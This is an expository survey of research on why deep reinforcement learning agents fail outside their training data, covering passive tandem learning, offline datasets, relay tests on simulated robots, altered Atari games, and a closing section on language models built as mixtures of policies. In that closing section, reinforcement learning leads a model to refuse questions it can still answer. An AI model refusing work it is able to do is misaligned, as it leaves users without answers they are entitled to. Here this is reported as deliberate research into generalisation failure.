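Fujimoto and colleagues also tested how much the error hurts performance. They trained agents to control a simulated hopping robot with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a policy network and a Q-network together. Agents that learned from another agent's data did significantly worse than the agent that produced it, whether the data came from a long, noisy training run or from an expert. In a third test, two agents trained at the same time from the same buffer, but only one chose the actions that filled it. The other fell far behind in every trial.

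*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) developed this last test into a series of experiments called tandem learning. The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

In the tandem set-up, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns as usual, while a passive agent learns only from the active agent's data. Both use Double-DQN, a version of DQN in which the current network picks the best next action and a delayed copy of the network estimates that action's value. The agents have the same architecture and train on the same batches in the same order, so they differ only in their random initial parameters and in which one collects the data. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million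 steps, and after each round both agents play separately for 500,000 steps to measure their scores.

The passive agent generally failed to learn what the active one learned from the same data. Ostrovski and colleagues found this gap, which they call the tandem effect, across 57 Atari games with three runs per game. They also found it in smaller control tasks and with another type of agent. Most of their more detailed tests used at least five runs each on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

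The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, the agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average across the 57 games. Not every disagreement matters. In Pong, for example, many actions have no lasting consequence. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

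### Why bootstrapping amplifies the failure without causing it

The two-state example might suggest that bootstrapping is to blame. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by changing the passive agent's targets. A Double-DQN target needs a choice of next action and a value for that action, and either can come from the active agent's networks:

| Next action chosen by | Its value supplied by | Passive agent's estimates |
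|---|---|---|
| Passive agent | Passive agent | Too high |
| Passive agent | Active agent | Close to the active agent's |
| Active agent | Passive agent | Lower than the active agent's |
| Active agent | Active agent | Not too high |

In the last row, both agents train on the same inputs and targets, so errors in the passive network's estimates can no longer enter its own targets. The passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games, and the gap between the two agents shrank only slightly. Bootstrapping therefore explains much of the overestimation, but not most of the passive agent's failure to learn.

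In a further test, the researchers removed bootstrapping by training a passive network to predict the returns that followed the recorded actions. This is ordinary regression, with no value estimates in the targets. The network started as a copy of a trained agent, and the data came from that agent's policy. Its prediction error on the recorded actions became small, but performance collapsed when a policy chose the actions it rated highest. When the network started from fresh parameters, it again predicted the returns well but never played better than a random policy.

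These results are possible because a target constrains only the value of the action in the recorded transition. A trained agent takes its preferred action most of the time, so the data contain little about the alternatives. A network can fit the data closely and still rate one of those alternatives too highly. When the passive agent plays, it picks that overrated action. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse by passing the overestimate on to other states, as in the two-state example. The agent would have made the wrong choice even without bootstrapping.

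### How the choice of data changes the gap

If missing actions are the cause, data with more varied actions should help. Ostrovski and colleagues made the active agent act randomly more often, and the passive agent's score rose as a fraction of the active agent's. They used this relative measure because more random behaviour also lowered the active agent's score. Greedier behaviour widened the gap between the two agents. Adding randomness to the environment through "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. Sticky actions make outcomes more varied but add few new choices.

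Giving the passive agent a larger buffer also helped, though less than one might expect. The active agent always trained on the latest million transitions, while the passive agent could draw on a longer history. The larger buffer mostly delayed the point at which the passive agent fell behind.

In the forked version of the experiment, an agent trains normally and is then split into two copies. The active copy stops learning but keeps playing, and the passive copy continues to learn from the resulting data. Both copies start with the same parameters, so initial differences cannot explain a later gap. Although the passive copy started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The decline was less severe when the active copy behaved more randomly.

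Performance declined more slowly when the passive copy trained on the frozen contents of the last replay buffer than when it trained on an unlimited supply of new transitions from the frozen policy. The buffer was finite, but its data came from many successive policies and therefore covered more of the alternatives. Another variant let the active copy learn for a million steps, reset it to its state at the fork, and repeated the cycle. This produced unlimited data from changing policies, which worked better than data from one frozen policy, but not clearly better than the frozen buffer.

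The most effective remedy was to let the passive agent act. Both agents played and filled separate buffers, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of the two. When 10% to 20% of its data were its own, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. An agent's own transitions are especially useful because they contain the actions whose values it currently overestimates. The result suggests that agents sharing a pool of experience can each use a great deal of the others' data, provided that each keeps adding some of its own.

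### What the network contributes

Insufficient training does not explain the tandem effect. The passive agent performed worse when it made more updates for each update of the active agent. This is consistent with Hussing and colleagues' finding that heavy training on a small buffer inflates the values of missing actions. Switching to Adam, a more effective optimiser than the original, improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

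The passive network can also represent a good solution, because it has the same architecture as the active one. In one test, it learned to copy the active network's values for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games, but a gap remained in others, so information about all the actions in the recorded states was not always enough.

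Sharing layers was more effective. The passive agent used the first layers of the active network and trained only the rest. The more layers it shared, the better it performed, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final, linear layer. This fits the view that the harm comes from how a flexible network generalises to state-action pairs whose values the data don't determine. The effect of network shape is less clear. According to the paper's main text, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones, but the appendix reports the opposite for both.

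From these results, Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something explicitly restrains it. The evidence for this broad claim comes mainly from DQN-type agents on video games, and other algorithms can behave differently. QR-DQN, which estimates the distribution of returns instead of only their average, did much better than Double-DQN as a passive learner in some games and worse in others.

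### Which algorithms need coverage and which need quality

The tandem experiments vary the data indirectly, through the agent that collects them. The 150 datasets in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* vary directly in quality and coverage, which the paper calls trajectory quality (TQ) and state-action coverage (SACo). The nine algorithms trained on them fall into four groups:

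| Algorithms | How they learn | Datasets on which they did well |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Copy the recorded actions | High TQ |
| DQN, QR-DQN, REM | Learn Q-values without restricting the actions | High SACo |
| BVE, MCE | Estimate the behaviour policy's values, then choose the highest-rated action | Mostly high SACo, but results varied widely |
| BCQ, CQL, CRR | Keep the policy close to the recorded actions | High TQ, high SACo or moderate levels of both |

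The third group resembles the tandem tests without the maximum in the target. Its algorithms, Behavior Value Estimation and Monte-Carlo Estimation, learn the values of the policy that collected the data. But they still choose among all actions at the end, so they have the same weakness when coverage is low. The algorithms in the fourth group avoid choosing unfamiliar actions at this final step. One of them, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty that lowers the estimates of actions that are too rare in the data. On average, the fourth group outperformed the DQN family, and its advantage was largest on datasets with high TQ and low SACo.

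The scores probably understate the danger of poor coverage. The researchers tested each policy at intervals and kept its best result, so a policy that performed well and later collapsed, as the passive agents did, still received a high score. Choosing the best result also requires testing policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do. All six environments were also deterministic and had few actions.

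### How evenly the data should be spread

Unlike SACo, entropy takes account of how evenly the data are spread. It is

H = −Σ μ(s, a) ln μ(s, a)

where μ is the share of each pair, and e to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common pairs. If each room in the three-room example counts as one pair, the dataset has three of them, but its shares of 90%, 9% and 1% are equivalent to only 1.43 equally common ones.

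*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of weighting the data on eight problems small enough to solve exactly. Broader, higher-entropy distributions did better, even when they differed greatly from the current policy's distribution, so on-policy data were not always preferable. The value estimates diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments. This is compatible with the tandem results, in which passive agents could fail without runaway growth in their values.

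An even spread has a theoretical advantage when nobody knows which pairs will matter. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, prove that the uniform distribution minimises the worst-case value of the density ratio averaged over the pairs met in use. In the three-room example, the worst case is a test entirely in the third room, which gives a ratio of 100. If the rooms had equal shares of the data, no test could give a ratio above 3.

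Their smallest example shows that each action's share of the data matters even when the data include every action. The agent acts in two states, and rewards are not discounted. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode 99% of the time, while action 2 gives −10 and leads to the second state. In the second state, action 1 gives −35, action 2 gives 30, and both end the episode. The agent should choose action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second.

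The difficulty is that the estimator uses the same parameter w for action 1 in both states. Its estimate is w in the first state and 1.25w in the second, so no value of w can match both 100 and −35. Let p be the first state's share of the data on action 1. If one ignores the 1% chance of reaching the second state, the best fit is

w = (100p − 43.75(1 − p)) / (p + 1.5625(1 − p))

With equal shares, w is about 22. The estimate for action 1 in the second state is 27, below the 30 for action 2. In the first state, the estimate for action 2 is −10 + 30 = 20, below the 22 for action 1, so the agent chooses correctly in both states. At p = 0.7, w rises to about 49. The estimate for action 1 in the second state rises to 61, above the estimate for action 2. Bootstrapping raises the estimate for action 2 in the first state to −10 + 61 = 51, above the 49 for action 1. The agent makes the wrong choice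 in both states and loses 45 instead of earning 100.

Santos and colleagues found that both choices were right only when p was close to 0.5, and that neither was right when p exceeded about 0.65. When the agent collected its own data and explored only 5% of the time, its estimates oscillated, because each change in its preferences changed the shares. Smaller replay buffers produced larger oscillations.

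Their main experiments used DQN and CQL in six environments, with networks large enough to represent the optimal values. They generated datasets from policies of known quality, then added transitions to some of them so that every state-action pair occurred at least once. DQN often failed on data from a near-optimal policy, and adding transitions improved its performance substantially. CQL learned well from the near-optimal data with or without the added transitions.

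Full coverage was not always necessary. In the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, DQN reached 94% of the maximum normalised reward with uniform data and 97% with data from a good policy that acted randomly 30% of the time. Those datasets from the good policy covered only 68% of the state-action pairs on average.

Even when the data included every state-action pair, both algorithms did worse as the data moved further from the distribution of an optimal policy. Santos and colleagues suggest that such data hinder the spread of correct values from state to state. The small weight of rare pairs in the loss may also contribute.

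### Why a large replay record can be enough

Results were much more favourable with the DQN Replay Dataset. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and stored every transition, about 50 million per agent. They then trained new agents on the stored data without further play. The table gives the new agents' scores after five times as many updates as the original agents had made, where 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained DQN agent.

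| Offline agent | Median score | Games won against fully trained DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

Random ensemble mixture (REM) keeps many Q-value estimates and trains a different random weighted average of them on each batch. None of these agents had to stay close to the recorded actions.

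In a summary published under the same title, Agarwal and Norouzi (2020) attribute the contrast with earlier failures to the dataset's size and composition and the choice of algorithm. When trained on a random 10% of each record, QR-DQN and REM still performed about as well as fully trained DQN on most of the five games tested, but with 1% their performance fell drastically. In a separate test, the agents learned from only the first 20 million frames of play (about 5 million transitions) and, on most games, outperformed the best policy from that period.

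The mix of policies behind a dataset matters because an action that a later policy neglects may have been common earlier in the record. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on Atari with data from only one policy. Existing algorithms did worse than both online DQN and the policy that collected the data. A version of BCQ for discrete actions performed best, and the strongest algorithms also had the most stable value estimates.

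Ostrovski and colleagues likewise attribute the contrast with their own results to the amount of data. Their passive agent also received transitions from every stage of training, but its buffer held only the latest million at any one time. Evidence about older alternatives was therefore gone by the time the agent needed it to correct its value estimates.

The choice of algorithm also accounts for part of the difference. The offline DQN agent with the original optimiser remained below its online counterpart, much as a passive agent would. Adam raised the offline score above 100%, but that score was still measured against an online agent using the older optimiser. Adam improved both agents in the tandem tests, so some of the gain comes from a better learner rather than a smaller gap between offline and online agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm had a similar effect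 on simulated robots. DDPG did poorly when trained on a DDPG agent's stored experience, while TD3, a later algorithm that uses the lower of two value estimates, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data.

Even with 50 million transitions, the offline agents' performance began to fall after a certain number of updates, and the researchers chose when to stop training by testing the agents in the games. The large and varied dataset made good policies possible, but training on fixed data was still unstable.

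### Tests with a learned model of the environment

Agents such as DreamerV3, which practise inside a learned model of the environment, might avoid the problem. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so another agent's data should in principle be just as useful for learning the model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with DreamerV3 on 31 robot and game tasks in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They compared an active agent with two offline agents. One received the active agent's training batches in their original order, as in the tandem experiments, and the other had access to all of the active agent's data from the start.

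Both offline agents generally did worse than the active one. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median cell on its final route had 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 on the route of the agent with the complete record and 37 on the tandem agent's route. The offline policies had learned to exploit errors in their models and headed into parts of the maze that the data barely covered. The active agent made similar errors while learning, but its own attempts produced the data that corrected them.

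Chen, Shi and colleagues gave the offline agents a model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. The offline agents still underperformed, though by varying amounts, so the model was not the only weak point. Similarly, in the tandem test with identical targets, correct information about the recorded actions did not produce a correct policy.

The remedies were also similar. Data collected partly for exploration reduced the loss, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough for high performance. Another agent collected new data when its model's errors indicated that it had reached unfamiliar states, and it recovered the active agent's performance with additional interactions equal to 6% of its offline dataset. Extrapolation error is still a central topic in the offline learning chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents BCQ, CQL and several other algorithms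 as different ways to control actions outside the data.

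## How agents fail outside the states they trained on

An agent that collects its own data can correct its value estimates, but only in the states it visits. Standard tests rarely expose errors in other states, because test episodes begin from the same starting states as training episodes and then follow the agent's own policy. A walking robot can pass such a test almost every time and still fall when its controller takes over from a position that another controller reached.

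### Taking over from another agent

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) measured how common it is for agents to fail outside the states they trained on. They used relay evaluation, a test in which an agent takes over in the middle of another trained agent's successful run. They call the other agent a stranger because the two trained independently.

The test is fair only if some policy could succeed from the state where the agent takes over. Randomly chosen states could include ones where the robot has tipped so far that it will fall under any policy. Lan and colleagues therefore use only controllable states. A state is controllable if some high-return run passes through it and continues for at least L more steps. The stranger's run shows that a policy can keep the robot going from there, so a fall can be attributed to the new agent.

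The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, 160 agents in total. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a robust variant of PPO (SA-PPO for the humanoid and ATLA-PPO for the other robots) that trains agents to withstand small disturbances in their observations. The researchers ran each agent 200 times, kept its 100 runs with the highest returns, and sampled five states from each of those runs. The other agents for the same robot then took over in these states and had to continue for 500 steps. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, usually because the robot had fallen.

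The table gives average failure rates, in per cent, when the stranger had trained with the same algorithm. The figures in parentheses are the strangers' failure rates when they continued from their own states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.92) | 60.5 (0.62) | 81.6 (3.9) | 77.0 (0.12) |
| Walker2d, two legs | 26.9 (0.78) | 36.9 (0.31) | 70.1 (0.00) | 76.2 (0.64) |
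| Hopper, one leg | 32.6 (0.37) | 19.8 (0.53) | 56.5 (0.85) | 39.5 (0.01) |
| Ant, four legs | 2.7 (0.63) | 10.0 (1.11) | 3.5 (1.03) | 3.8 (1.26) |

On the humanoid, PPO agents failed on 81.6% of the states from other PPO agents, although the agents that produced those states failed on only 3.9%. For SAC, the rates were 38.0% and 0.92%. Failure rates could be even higher on states from agents trained with a different algorithm. TD3 agents failed on 96.2% of the humanoid states from SA-PPO agents.

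SAC had the lowest failure rates in most pairings. Lan and colleagues suggest this is because SAC rewards varied actions during training, but the comparison is not quite even. The SAC and TD3 agents trained for three million steps and the PPO agents for one million. Agents trained with the same algorithm also differed widely in how often they failed from states reached by other agents. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation of the failure rate was 33.9 percentage points.

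Several checks suggest the failures were real. Most happened soon after the takeover. SAC humanoid agents failed on 30.7% of other SAC agents' states within 100 steps, compared with 38.0% within 500. The simulator's rule for ending episodes was also not too strict. The failure rate was still 30.6% when the robot could continue after an apparent fall and only returns below 500 counted as failures, compared with a normal return of about 2,800 over that period.

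The choice of strangers made more difference. SAC agents failed on only 16.6% of the humanoid states from SAC agents with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and network size. Lan and colleagues think some of these strangers ran more slowly, which would make it easier to take over from them. A relay failure rate therefore depends on both the test agent and the stranger.

### Different postures and different states

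To see why the agents failed, the researchers recorded 5,000 states from each of six humanoid agents, the best two from each of SAC, TD3 and PPO. They projected the states onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar data points close together. The six agents' states formed clusters with almost no overlap, even for two agents trained with the same algorithm. In videos, each agent kept the robot balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture that differed from the other agents' postures. An agent that takes over from another must therefore move the robot from an unfamiliar posture to its own without letting it fall.

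Lan and colleagues report separate clusters for all four robots, yet agents for the ant rarely failed. The ant's four legs keep it stable while the new agent corrects its posture. Poor coverage is most dangerous where a few wrong actions lead to a state from which no policy can recover.

The agents' value estimates partly indicated these failures. The table shows the average Q-value that SAC agents assigned to their chosen action in their own states and in those of other SAC agents.

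| Robot | Own states | Strangers' states, success | Strangers' states, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

Q-values were lowest in states where the agent went on to fail, but they were also low in many of the strangers' states that the agent handled well. On the humanoid, agents that succeeded from strangers' states earned 2,733 on average over the next 500 steps, almost as much as the strangers' 2,743, although their Q-values there were only about half as high as in their own states. Q-values also varied so much that the ranges for success and failure overlapped. A low Q-value is therefore better evidence that a state is unfamiliar than that the agent will fail there.

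### Starting training from other agents' states

If agents fail because they have never practised in such states, they should improve when some training episodes start there. Lan and colleagues tested this with SAC. They trained between 1 and 16 other SAC agents and collected states from the best 75% of their runs. A new agent then started about 90% of its training episodes from these states, with a limit of 100 steps per episode. Its remaining episodes started normally and had a limit of 1,000 steps. If every episode had run to its limit, those starting from the collected states would have made up about 47% of the training steps.

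The new agent used only the strangers' states and chose its own actions from there. The researchers left the strangers' transitions out of its replay buffer because most algorithms handle unfamiliar actions poorly, as the passive agents in the tandem experiments did.

The table shows failure rates on the humanoid, in per cent. The agents used for testing were different from those that supplied the training states.

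| Agents supplying states | SAC strangers | TD3 strangers | PPO strangers | SA-PPO strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 33.6 | 48.8 | 83.8 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 59.3 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 22.9 | 41.5 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 30.6 | 71.9 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 24.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 25.0 | 58.1 |

Adding states from a single agent made the results worse, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's way of running. Adding states from eight agents cut the failure rate on SAC strangers' states by more than two thirds. The rate also fell on states from strangers trained with other algorithms, even though all the added states came from SAC agents. Going from 8 to 16 agents produced no clear further improvement. Lan and colleagues suggest that the humanoid can run in too many ways for 16 agents to cover. On the simpler robots, adding states from eight agents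 lowered the failure rate on SAC strangers' states to 8.1% for Walker2d and 4.0% for Hopper.

The method's main drawback is the extra training. With 16 other agents, it needs 17 training runs, or 51 million steps instead of three million. Performance from the normal starting states hardly declined, although the humanoid's failure rate there rose from 0.62% to 2.65%.

### Starting training from the agent's own past

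An agent's policy changes during training, so its own history can also supply varied starting states. Lan and colleagues' second remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), uses these states and requires no other agents. It adds three steps to normal SAC training:

1. After each episode, STA stores the states from which the agent earned a high reward over the next 50 steps. This approximates the test for a controllable state without requiring the whole episode to go well.
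2. For about 90% of new episodes, it draws five candidates at random from the stored states, leaving out those whose reward is now too low compared with the agent's best results.
3. It starts the episode from the candidate with the lowest current Q-value, and the agent plays for up to 100 steps.

STA thus returns the agent to states that it once handled well but now rates poorly. Both remedies performed far better than standard SAC, as these failure rates on SAC strangers' states show:

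| Robot | Standard SAC | States from 16 other agents | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

STA did best on the humanoid, where it also reduced failures on states from SA-PPO stranger agents from 83.8% to 25.2%. Using 16 other agents worked better than STA on Hopper, probably because such a simple robot has few ways of moving and the other agents had covered most of them. STA used the same three million steps as standard SAC and did not lower returns from the normal starting states.

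The choice of starting state mattered. With one random candidate instead of five, the humanoid failed on 19.7% of SAC strangers' states. Keeping more old data was not enough either. SAC agents that stored all three million transitions still failed on 34.1% of these states, and on Walker2d they failed more often than with the standard buffer. Old transitions record what an earlier policy did, whereas restarting from an old state shows what happens when the current policy acts there. This matches the tandem experiments, in which passive agents improved once they could add their own transitions.

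STA agents still ran in a single posture and returned to it after taking over from a stranger. The states they had visited in the past were more varied than any one stranger's but didn't cover many of the strangers' states, so at least part of the gain came from better generalisation.

Both remedies need a simulator that can place the agent in a chosen state, as did the partway starts that helped agents in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Physical robots can rarely be placed in a chosen state. STA also needs a way to recognise promising states, and the 50-step rule would work poorly if rewards were rare. The researchers set the cut-off for old states separately for each robot and compared cut-offs on the relay test itself, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. They did not test either remedy on the ant or with any algorithm other than SAC.

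### Robot arms that master different regions

Agents trained on the same broad range of tasks can still end up with different gaps. In *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019) trained DDPG agents to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to within 10 centimetres of a goal. The goals came from the arm's whole workspace, and each condition had five runs of 20,000 episodes. Agents controlling two joints learned the task well, but those controlling three or more reached fewer than half of the goals.

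The researchers then compared two of the three-joint policies, which each reached about 40% of their goals. They tested both on 10,000 random goals and mapped the results for a horizontal slice of the workspace, between 70 and 80 centimetres above the base. Each policy reached nearly every goal in some regions and failed in others, and these regions differed clearly between the two. The algorithm, settings and task were identical, so Lewis and colleagues infer that chance differences early in training may strongly influence which regions a policy learns to reach.

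An average success rate does not show whether two policies fail on the same goals. If each policy succeeds on 40% of the goals, the share on which at least one succeeds is 40% when they succeed on exactly the same goals, 64% (1 − 0.6²) when their successes are independent, and 80% when their successes never overlap. The map shows that the two policies differed in one slice but does not give the combined figure for the whole workspace. Lewis and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of policies for different regions might do better than a single policy, but they did not test one.

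Training on a smaller region helped only if the region was easy. When all goals lay in a box at least 50 centimetres in front of the base, success rose to nearly 100% within 1,000 episodes in all five runs with the three-joint arm. Success fell to about 20% when the goals lay in a box around the base. Common benchmarks use goal regions similar to the distant box, so a high score on them is weak evidence of success in the rest of the workspace.

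### Small changes to a familiar game

Relay evaluation uses states that other agents reach in normal play. An agent may also meet situations that exploring its training environment would never produce, however long it explored. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such situations in the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along a grid of line segments, earns a reward for filling each one and loses if it touches an enemy. The researchers built a copy of the game in which they could change one element at a time, and used it to test an advanced version of DQN that learned from the screen image.

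In one example, the game began with a single segment already filled in. This left less work to finish the level, yet the trained agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward. Every normal game starts with an empty grid, so no policy could have reached this state during training, and its density ratio is infinite however much the agent explores.

The agent also did badly when the player started in a random position. In both cases it mostly stood still and often lost without filling a segment. To check whether the altered games were too difficult, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each one and compared its reward with that of the standard agent in the normal game:

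| Change to the game | Reward of an agent trained with the change, relative to normal play |
|---|---|
| One segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

Most of the altered games were therefore playable. The exception was the version with fewer enemies. Even the agent trained on that version did poorly, so a low score there is weak evidence against the standard agent.

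The researchers also used an early form of relay test, starting the agent midway through games that other agents or people had played. The standard agent overestimated how well it would do from these states, and overestimated even more in the altered games. In normal play, its errors were small and roughly balanced around zero. In the relay evaluation on the humanoid, by contrast, Q-values fell in unfamiliar states. This may be because SAC trains on the lower of two value estimates, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Since an agent can overestimate its prospects in unfamiliar states, a high value estimate doesn't prove that a state is safe or familiar.

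More varied training helped most. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions outperformed the standard agent in every condition, and it earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games and when it took over from human players. Training an agent longer on the usual distribution slightly reduced its performance in altered games, even though its scores in the unaltered games improved.

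### When training in the test environment is not best

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent should always train in the environment where it will have to perform, using 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout rebuilt on small grids. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics better indoors, without wind, even when the match is outdoors.

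They changed each game's transition probabilities. If an action leads to a particular state with probability p, the altered probability is

(|S| × p + δ) / (|S| + Σδ)

where |S| is the number of states, δ is a random number drawn for that transition from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A transition that was impossible in the original game can now occur occasionally, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square. The standard deviation of δ was 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise.

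One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another trained in the original game, and both were tested in the noisy game. The main experiments used tabular Q-learning and SARSA, a similar method whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

The agents trained without noise often did better than those trained in the test environment. On one PacMan grid, this held at both noise levels, with both algorithms and with two exploration rules. Bono and colleagues found similar results in Pong, Breakout and a version of PacMan where ghosts could teleport. On another PacMan grid, however, the agents trained in the test environment did better.

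Which kind of agent does better seems to depend on what the two kinds explored. For each game, the researchers took all state-action pairs that either kind had visited and calculated the share that only one kind had visited. In PacMan and Pong, this share was larger on average in games where training in the test environment was better. Where the agents trained without noise did as well or better, both kinds had usually explored nearly the same pairs. A separate analysis found positive correlations between the share and the advantage of noise-free training, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. The group comparison implies negative correlations, so the sign of one of the two measures was probably reversed.

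These results are consistent with the convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning, which describes unlimited training. Noise-free training can have an advantage only when learning is incomplete, as it may be after 1,000 episodes. Noise makes the outcome of each action more variable, so an agent may need more data to estimate the action's value. If the agent visits the same state-action pairs in the noise-free game, it can get the coverage it needs with more consistent learning targets. Bono and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning, where differences between the training and test states can do more harm.

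### Selecting among 20 policies in a language model

An agent can also fail in a new situation that it is able to handle. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours, some of which fail outside the training tasks.

Their simplest model contains two component policies, named Alice and Bob. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question labelled A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The researchers first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate examples of both policies, so that it acted as each about half the time. It stated the policy's name before answering, which showed which policy it was following. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers only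 on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model had learned to act as Alice under both labels, so it refused questions labelled B even though it could still answer the same questions when they were labelled A.

A larger version uses six labels, A to F. Each component policy answers on three labels and refuses on the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three labels out of six, so the model contains 20 policies. Each is named after the three labels it answers on, such as ADF.

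Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture policy:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w₂₀π₂₀(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and wᵢ is the weight of policy i. In their idealised analysis, the component policies stay fixed and training changes only the weights. Each weight is proportional to e to the power ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is an adjustable score. The score changes at the rate

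wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn more than the mixture gain in score and the others lose. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, over time, the weight of every policy with less than the maximum reward falls to zero.

Suppose training rewards correct answers only on A and B, with the same number of questions on each. Let q be a policy's accuracy when it answers.

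| Policies | Number | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on both A and B | 4 | q |
| Answer on either A or B | 12 | q/2 |
| Answer on neither | 4 | 0 |

Selection therefore leaves ABC, ABD, ABE and ABF. All four answer on A and B, but each of C, D, E and F has only one policy that answers on it. If the four policies keep equal weights, accuracy on each of those labels is q/4, half of what it was when all 20 policies were equally likely.

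| Weights | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 policies equal | q/2 | q/2 | q/2 | q/2 | q/2 | q/2 |
| Predicted after training on A and B, four policies equal | q | q | q/4 | q/4 | q/4 | q/4 |
| Predicted after training on A, D and F | q | 0 | 0 | q | 0 | q |
| Reported after training on A, D and F | about 60% | 0 | 0 | about 60% | 0 | about 60% |

Barzdukas and colleagues trained on A, D and F, for which ADF is the only policy with the maximum reward. The probability of ADF rose to almost 1, and accuracy on the three labels left out of training fell to zero, as the analysis predicts. They report no run on A and B alone, so the figures for that case are still predictions.

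The four remaining policies would probably not keep equal weights. Among policies with the same maximum reward, any initial lead grows, because a policy with more weight gains score faster. Let v = e^(−η), so a smaller v means a larger weight. Training lowers v by the same amount for all four. If ABC starts at 0.8 and ABD at 1.0, ABC has 1.25 times the weight of ABD. Once both have fallen by 0.6, to 0.2 and 0.4, ABC has twice the weight. The proof doesn't show whether one policy eventually takes all the weight. If ABC did, the model would answer on C with accuracy q and refuse on D, E and F. A test that always takes the model's most likely response could show this pattern much earlier, when ABC had only a small lead.

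Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues includes a tie of this kind. Questions were labelled with years from 2024 to 2027, and three policies answered up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused on later years. The examples used to build the model contained these policies in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Training on questions labelled 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. The 2025 policy started with about three times the weight of the 2026 policy. It rose to 81%, which left at most 19% for the 2026 policy and widened the ratio to more than four to one. Further training on 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the policies answered questions from that year and selecting among them could not create that ability.

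The researchers built these failures deliberately, so the experiments show that selection can cause such a collapse but not how often it does in ordinary training. But the effect does not depend on the artificial labels. When the two-policy model had to distinguish two sets of questions by their content alone, training on one set raised accuracy on that set from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on the other from 37% to zero.

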